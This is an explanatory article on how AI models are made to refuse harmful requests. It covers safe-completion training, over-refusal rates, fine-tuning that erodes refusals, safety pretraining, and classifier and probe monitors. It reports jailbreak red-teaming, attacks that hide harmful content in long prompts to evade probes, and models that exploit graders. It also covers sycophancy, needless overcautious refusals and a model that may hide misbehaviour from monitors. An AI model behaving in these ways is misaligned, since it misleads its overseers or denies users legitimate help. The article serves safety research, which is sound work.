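When a model is trained only to comply or refuse, its response depends heavily on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that begins "Tell me how to".

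Yuan and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the training to judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores helpfulness h and another scores safety s, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

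With made-up scores, the firework request might be rewarded like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and a referral to licensed professionals | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The model now has to judge whether its answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user seemed to be asking for instructions, so it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information is harmless.

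Two experiments tested the method. The first compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the method was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The second compared o3 with GPT-5, which was trained with the method. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones, but it also differed from o3 in many other ways.

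In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so a model trained to avoid bare refusals was almost certain to improve. The human ratings are stronger evidence because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

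The failures also became less serious. On biology questions that could help someone cause harm, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method uses steering to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

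### Refusal and over-refusal in 2026

Developers now use trained refusals as one layer among several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes combining them with classifiers and later detection of abuse. In OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the replies that were not refusals may have been useless to an attacker. The remaining failures could matter more than before, however, because Astra is the first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

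Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models describe mixed changes:

- **Sonnet 5.** In tests of cybersecurity requests in a coding tool, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.
- **Mythos 5 and Fable 5.** Anthropic reports very low over-refusal, but worse responses than before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the instructions placed before each conversation on its website largely dealt with the problems.
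- **Opus 5.** Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, together with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.
- **Mythos 5.1.** This model rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and over-refusal rates can be much higher on harder sets of harmless prompts, such as FalseReject.

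Gaebler and colleagues studied the trade-off between helpfulness and avoiding harm. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates certainty or helps with a harmful act. Their experiments used 89 of these, each with an adjustable weight in the reward. For each prompt, they picked the candidate answer with the highest total reward and fine-tuned an open model on it. When they gave more weight to fulfilling requests, all three models they tested became more helpful but also more harmful. Adjusting the weights lets developers choose the balance more deliberately, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

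### Learning to satisfy the grader

The main criticism of response alignment is that it trains a model to get high scores, which may not be the same as behaving well. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that language models can exploit its errors. The penalty for drifting doesn't solve this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments in which models trained with an explicit penalty got more reward for the same amount of drift, but did no better on what the reward was supposed to measure.

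Bai and colleagues found that early assistants trained for too long on the written principles added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their contractors had rewarded cautious answers, which taught the model to be cautious even when the answer was obvious.

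Defenders reply that developers can find such errors and correct the grader. Using separate criteria, Gaebler and colleagues found that their initial reward encouraged sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. To measure it, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed. After they penalised such changes, the trained models' answers depended much less on users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training. In another experiment, they used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rewards built from the criteria reproduced much less of it.

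This is good evidence that a developer can correct a known error, but weaker evidence about errors that nobody has thought to look for. The models also learned from answers selected from a fixed set, which gave them less opportunity to exploit the grader than reinforcement learning would. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit criteria scored by language models.

Results from released models also support the defenders. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In Yuan and colleagues' study, human reviewers who didn't know the grading policy preferred the newly trained models, so the training did more than raise scores from one automatic grader. The study's reward models received only the prompt and final answer, which avoids directly rewarding a chain of thought for looking safe.

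A reasoning model may work out that someone is grading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", the name for written reasoning in which a model considers what grade or reward its work will earn. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after training, so Astra could not have learned to pass those tests. The company still warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

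Gonzales (2026) reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than earlier models but acknowledges that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor. The forum post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that a model that misbehaves less often in tests but gets better at hiding its actions is "exactly the scary combination". Fewer failures in tests could mean that training worked or that the model hides its misbehavior better, and researchers need evidence beyond test scores and the chain of thought to tell which.

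## Does it matter how early in training the intervention comes?

Response alignment usually comes at the end of training and makes unwanted replies rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so later training may bring them back. Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot on their own material, such as customer service conversations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new material contains nothing harmful.

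The researchers used two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They trained two aligned models on each collection for one pass, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
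| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. An attacker could also look for the harmless data that does the most damage, and a provider that checks customers' training data for harmful text would not detect it.

### What harmless fine-tuning changes

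*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested whether models forget which requests are harmful. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

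The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Training on Alpaca usually weakened refusals, while training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did so in only one of the eight models. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, a version of Llama 3.1 gave a numbered plan when asked how to rob a bank. After the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, it still refused.

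Cao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifier worked about as well as before at the last token of the request in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The models therefore still contained the information that a request was harmful, but that information no longer reliably led to a refusal.

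A classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. This classifier was also less accurate on requests from other sources, even before fine-tuning. Still, the result suggests that developers need to protect the link between recognising harm and refusing. One proposal is to establish that link during pretraining.

### How SafeLM's developers changed the training data

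SafeLM, from *Safety Pretraining*, has 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), using a language model and a smaller classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples. They then made four changes to the pretraining data:

- **Rewriting.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote unsafe pages to explain the harm, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. A page showing a postcard of a lynching in 1920 became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
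- **Refusal dialogues.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. The developers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, so that refusals appeared in many settings.
- **Moral education.** The same language model turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
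- **A harmfulness tag.** The developers inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in unsafe text. The number of tags was 5% of the text's length, and safe text had none.

Korbak and colleagues used their "good" token to request clean text. SafeLM's tag works as a warning, because the model learns to predict it wherever the text looks unsafe. If tags fill about one position in twenty in unsafe text and never appear elsewhere, an ideal model would give

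p(tag comes next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

A tag probability of 0.04 would then mean the text is about 80% likely to be unsafe. The developers can read the tag probability at any point without running a separate classifier.

### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search writes several versions of a text side by side and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search uses the tag to remove risky versions first. With k versions in progress, each step works as follows:

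1. Extend every version with each of its most likely next tokens.
2. For each extended version, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the k versions with the highest overall probability.

Suppose that k is 1, the text so far is "People from that town are", and the model has four candidates with these made-up probabilities:

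| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the text is unsafe | Probability of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| vermin | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| friendly | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| lazy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| tired | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Ordinary beam search would choose "vermin". Safe Beam Search discards "vermin" and "lazy", then chooses "friendly" because it is more probable than "tired". It always discards half the candidates, even if all of them are harmless, and keeps the other half even if all of them are harmful. Anyone who downloads the model can also switch to ordinary sampling.

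### After a course of school mathematics

Before any fine-tuning, a model pretrained on ordinary data gave harmful completions to 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for SafeLM. The developers then trained all their models on conversations that included about 10% refusals. Afterwards the models looked similarly safe, with attack success rates the developers describe as near zero.

The differences returned when the developers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K. The table shows the attack success rates after this fine-tuning, with ingredients added one at a time.

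| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same with the harmfulness tag | About 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with the tag only in instruction tuning | About 30% |

Filtering alone gave the worst result. The developers' explanation is that a model needs some exposure to harmful text, an idea that Li and colleagues tested with 4chan posts. Average scores on general benchmarks barely changed, from 42.8% with unfiltered text to 42.9% with the rewriting, refusals and moral education.

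The comparison between an early and a late tag does not isolate the effect of timing, because the late-tag model had ordinary pretraining, while the early-tag model was apparently also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The lowest rate probably also depends on Safe Beam Search. The fall from 20.0% to about 8% is a fairer estimate of the combined effect of the tag and the search.

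The ordinary model's attack success rate before fine-tuning may also have been higher than "near zero". The developers say that fine-tuning on mathematics nearly quadrupled the rate, so if it ended at 38.8%, it started at about 10%.

SafeLM's developers found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless prompts that look harmful. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an outside test in which SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while the paper's own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When its researchers fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own conversations, its over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's robustness may therefore come from refusing too much. That robustness may also hold only under harmless fine-tuning, since O'Brien and colleagues did not find the SafeLM models consistently harder to corrupt on purpose.

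### Changing the starting point

SafeLM's developers had applied their changes from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of them tested other starting points. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, they used only safe text, and they trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

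The best starting point depended on how the model wrote its answers:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The optimised jailbreaks add a string of tokens to the request, which a program adjusts until the model is more likely to comply.

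Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning basic language and facts before it trains on the safety material. But Safe Beam Search needs accurate tag probabilities, and an early start gives the model more practice at predicting the tag. In support of this, simple classifiers separated safe from unsafe text most accurately when they used the internal activity of models trained with the tag from the start. Both explanations are still hypotheses, and neither accounts for the result with optimised jailbreaks.

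Starting the intervention early did not reduce general ability. The average benchmark score was 37.2% when it began at the start of training and 35.6% when it began 60% of the way through. Much of the gap came from factual recall on TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7% and 5.8%. The rewritten pages probably contained facts that the safe-only text lacked.

Models whose intervention started later were also trained on less safety material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Quantity can't explain all of the results, though, because the model trained on the most safety material was not always the safest. A more serious limitation is that no model was trained on raw harmful text first, so the experiment doesn't test the usual argument for intervening early, which is that bad behavior is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

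### Values last longer than refusals

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a better test of timing than Korbak and colleagues' comparison, because its early and late models learned from the same tokens.

The researchers wanted the model to learn the character of its future assistant during pretraining. They used SafeLM's classifier to find harmful documents and selected an equal quantity of harmless text. Together, these made up about 10% of the documents. A language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a first-person comment based on a written set of principles. The researchers inserted the comment at that point, after a special token that marks the assistant's voice. The comments averaged 53 tokens and increased the training data by about 0.5%.

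The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One model's data included the comments throughout pretraining, another's only in the final phase, and a third's in both. Two comparison models were trained without comments, and one of these was not trained on harmful documents either. All five then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep receiving the drug. The model with early comments chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than a model with no comments.

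Against jailbreaks, however, late comments worked at least as well as early ones. All the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the comparison models.

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Attack success on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. The models with early comments still did better than the others on the moral dilemmas, although every model got worse. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, attack success stayed at about 2% for all the models. A developer who controls the later training can therefore protect refusals by adding a small number of these examples, without changing the pretraining.

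This seems to conflict with SafeLM, whose pretraining did protect refusals. The safety material may explain the difference, since SafeLM's data included many complete conversations in which someone refuses a request, whereas the comments mostly expressed opinions about a document. The later training also differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

The evidence on values also has weaknesses. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to written options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they answered freely. The advantage in the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning the model on conversations written in the same style as the comments, and most of it disappeared when the fine-tuning used ordinary answers to the same prompts.

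### The last text before fine-tuning

Two other experiments support adding safety material late in pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a model of about a billion parameters, already trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, with a different kind of text for each copy. One copy's text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques, and another's consisted of ordinary web pages. After identical instruction tuning, all six refused harmful requests at almost the same rate.

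The researchers next applied direct preference optimisation with general preference data. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced a similar difference. A safety test after instruction tuning would not have detected this difference, so Lu and colleagues recommend that developers also report which text a model was trained on last.

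The safety text gave this protection only when it came at the end of training, and the effect depended on how much of it there was relative to the earlier training data. In the main experiment, the 500 million tokens of safety text were about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. When the researchers started from a copy trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the same amount was only about 0.01%, and the protection almost disappeared. Keeping the share at 1% would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text.

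Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, got a larger effect from about 200 million tokens by changing what the model learned from the text. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning to the training of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt in a large set, the model wrote a document covering the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. The format was the same for mathematical problems and harmful requests, and a larger model discarded poor examples.

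This training reduced the average attack success rate from 25.4% to 4.9% in the largest model and from 30.4% to 8.4% in the smallest. Most of the improvement survived later fine-tuning on general data alone, as well as reinforcement learning with no reward for safety. Scores for general ability rose too, possibly in part because the new examples taught the pretrained models to answer questions in a chat format.

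Zhao and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded less often with their method than with methods based on SafeLM and on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI. But every comparison started from a Qwen model that had already finished pretraining, so the results don't show how those methods would perform if used from the start of pretraining. Tice and colleagues had found little benefit in starting early.

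Early and later interventions can be combined. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies how well models retain abilities in general, reports that three methods largely complement one another: early exposure, repeating old examples, and limiting how far later training changes the model.

### A warning from image models

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, studied the same problem in text-to-image models. They varied the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 9.6% and tested each model on 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which were meant to elicit unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs was 16.6% for the model trained with 0% unsafe images and 26.4% for the model trained with 9.6%.

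They then fine-tuned the models on a small collection of attractive images that four safety classifiers all judged safe. The share of unsafe outputs from the cleanest model rose to 25.3%, almost the level of the most contaminated model before fine-tuning. The most contaminated model also became less safe, so filtering still helped, but the gap between the two narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

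Fine-tuning may have made the images more realistic, and so made unsafe content easier for the classifiers to recognise. The experiment also tested only the removal of bad examples, not anything like SafeLM's refusals or moral lessons. It most closely resembles the SafeLM model trained only on the safest text, which also did badly after harmless fine-tuning. Both results suggest that filtering alone is a poor way to make safe behaviour last, although O'Brien and colleagues found that it can keep specialised knowledge out of a model even after long fine-tuning.

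### The costs of starting early

The evidence for early intervention comes from small models. SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest model trained with comments throughout pretraining has 3 billion. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage of early comments over late ones grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one. This is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers don't know whether the advantage would remain after the extensive reinforcement learning that large developers now use.

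Producing the safety text also takes computation. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes about 6. Rewriting 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would then take

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations

while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens would take

6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.1 × 10²¹ operations

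The rewriting would add about a quarter to the cost of training this small model. It would add a much smaller share for a large model, and developers can reuse the rewritten text.

Mistakes are more expensive to correct when the intervention comes in pretraining. A developer who finds a flaw in the fine-tuning data can repeat the fine-tuning, but a flaw in the pretraining data may require a new pretraining run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that putting specialised data into pretraining can still save money, because a smaller model can then match a larger one that has only been fine-tuned, and the smaller model costs less to run. That argument concerns performance in specialised fields and assumes the developer knows in advance what the model will need.

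This assumption is harder to defend for values. Companies revise their policies after release, and a rule that suits a children's tutor may not suit a tool for crime novelists. One experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle. The model with early comments still cited the missing principles at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while a model without comments never did. The researchers count this as a success because the values had carried over from pretraining, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to drop one of those principles.

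Early pretraining therefore suits broad principles that are unlikely to change, such as honesty, better than detailed rules about what to refuse. Developers can teach those rules later and repeat some of the examples whenever they train the model again, but they can't make customers who download the model and train it themselves repeat the examples too.

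## How are harmful prompts recognised before the model answers?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each request as it arrives and each answer as the model writes it, without changing the model's training. If the check flags something, the company can refuse, show a warning, pass the request to a weaker model or save it for human review. The check can be a separate classifier, a language model with a written policy in its prompt, or a small program that analyses the internal activity of the model about to answer.

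### Fixed categories and written policies

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines text classification as assigning predefined labels to a text. OpenAI's moderation model gives each text a score for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to give the category of harm. Llama Guard and a similar model, Granite Guardian, can label harm in either the prompt or the response (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a strict company can treat as unsafe and a lenient one as safe.

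A company that uses such a classifier also accepts its developer's definition of harm, and the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues showed that these definitions differ. Developers may choose categories partly because they are the easiest to label. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 372 studies and found that most dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, while few dealt with online harassment. Adding a category usually means collecting new examples and retraining the classifier.

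OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, avoids this retraining. The company using it supplies a policy written in ordinary language along with the text to be checked, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A gaming forum could edit one sentence of its policy to start allowing tips on cheating. The disadvantage is cost, because a language model has to process the policy and the conversation at every check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking everything with a model as capable as the one answering could double the cost of the service.

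### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but use them to produce training examples. The finished classifier is smaller and doesn't need the rules in its prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which they used against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

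1. The developers list harmful and harmless categories of content. In chemistry, "purifying restricted chemicals" is on the first list and "explaining high-school chemistry" on the second.
2. A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards accidental refusals.
3. Programs paraphrase and translate these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
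4. The developers add ordinary harmless requests and answers from contractors.
5. They fine-tune two classifiers on the result. The input classifier judges the request. The output classifier gives the answer a new score after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

The harmless list helps the classifier distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. Without it, the classifier might treat all chemistry as suspicious. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the lists and generate new examples.

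An early version was very hard to get past. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for a single technique that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, making it impractical to deploy.

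Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. In a test with automatically generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against a model with safety training alone and under 5% succeeded with the classifiers (4.4%, according to Anthropic). The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a figure based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000. The refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

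### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Neither the input classifier nor the output classifier had access to both the question and the answer. This is a problem because many answers can't be understood without the question. "Yes, but leave it for twenty minutes first" could be about bread dough or a dangerous reaction. The purpose of some requests also becomes clear only when the model starts to answer them.

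*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request, then checks the answer in the context of the request as the answer is being written. This increased the computation needed for the check by about 50%, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

Screening exchanges in two stages reduces the compute required. A less compute-intensive classifier examines every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses the answering model's internal activity. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision combines the scores from both stages.

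The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
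| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, though some of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, not from the two-stage design. How much refusals improved depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%.

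The three newer systems had too few vulnerabilities to rank them against each other. Together they had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is fairly good evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, although the questions and rewards changed between tests. Determined attackers have still defeated such filters, including one of these newer versions.

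### Probes

As a model processes a request, it produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had earlier found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

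Training a probe to score an answer as the model writes it is harder, because each label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges began with the same harmless question but only one became harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this by giving more weight in training to the tokens the probe already scores as most harmful. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual word can't stop an answer.

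Averaging over the whole text causes a different problem. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score 5 each, and the other 899,950 tokens in the prompt score −1. The average is

(50 × 5 − 899,950) / 900,000 ≈ −0.9997

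so the harmful passage makes almost no difference. Taking the highest score of any single token went too far the other way, and one probe of this kind flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The researchers' chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

They also combined this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify requests. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to Gemini. When it sent roughly 8% of cases to Gemini, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide in both comparisons. Google has since added probes for detecting cyber misuse to publicly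 available versions of Gemini.

### Finding harm within a long session

An AI agent that uses software tools may work for hours on one request, so a verdict on the whole session doesn't show the company when to step in. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, Reflection's open-weight model. The probe gives a new score after every token and keeps a running memory of the session. They trained it on about a million labelled passages so it could learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if Beam refused.

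The table compares it with Kimi K3, a large language model that classified each passage using a written policy. The researchers set both to flag about 5% of harmless sessions.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged at least once | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged at least once | 5.4% | 5.9% |

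The probe and Kimi K3 were almost equally good at recognising harmful sessions. The probe was much better at finding the harmful passages, but it also flagged more harmless ones. It had been trained on a million examples labelled in the same way as the test, whereas Kimi K3 was given only the policy. On another test, made up of single requests, the probe detected slightly more of the harmful ones than Kimi K3 did (78.7% vs 75.5%) but wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless ones (5.7% vs 2.9%).

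In 28% of the harmful sessions, the probe raised its first alarm after the first harmful passage, and in another 6% it raised no alarm. An alarm during a long task can still prevent later steps, but an operator can't rely on the probe to stop the first harmful step.

Running the probe only slightly reduced the amount of text Beam could produce for 64 simultaneous users, by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared Beam's processors.

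### Refusing only when a condition is met

A probe's score can also change the model's behaviour directly. Earlier researchers had found that adding a certain direction to a model's internal activity makes it refuse requests, including harmless ones. Conditional activation steering, which IBM researchers introduced in 2024, adds that direction only when the prompt meets a condition.

The developer first finds two directions. The condition direction c separates the model's activity on harmful prompts from its activity on harmless ones, and the refusal direction v separates refusals from helpful answers. In simplified form, the program then changes the hidden state h as follows:

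h′ = h + αv if similarity(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Here α sets how strongly the program pushes the model towards refusal, and θ is the similarity threshold. Suppose θ is 0.4. A request to write "People from that town are vermin" might have a similarity of 0.6, so the program would add the refusal direction. A question about keeping vermin out of a barn might have a similarity of 0.2, so the model would answer it normally.

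This method does not require changing the model's parameters, and a developer can set different conditions for different subjects. But a mistake in the condition directly affects the answer, because a harmful prompt below the threshold gets no extra protection and the model may refuse a harmless prompt above it.

Campbell and colleagues propose correcting harmful answers instead of blocking them. A small add-on to the language model sorts each response into one of six types of harm or none, and another add-on, trained for that type, rewrites the response. The first add-on scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Another classifier, Granite Guardian, supplied the labels, so the score mainly measures agreement with that classifier.

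### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service receives 10 million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the result is

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct alarms

0.005 × 9,999,000 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

Fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts are harmful. In general, if a share π of prompts is harmful, and the classifier catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

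p(harmful | flagged) = rπ / [ rπ + f(1 − π) ]

When π is very small, f has far more influence on the result than r:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 66% |

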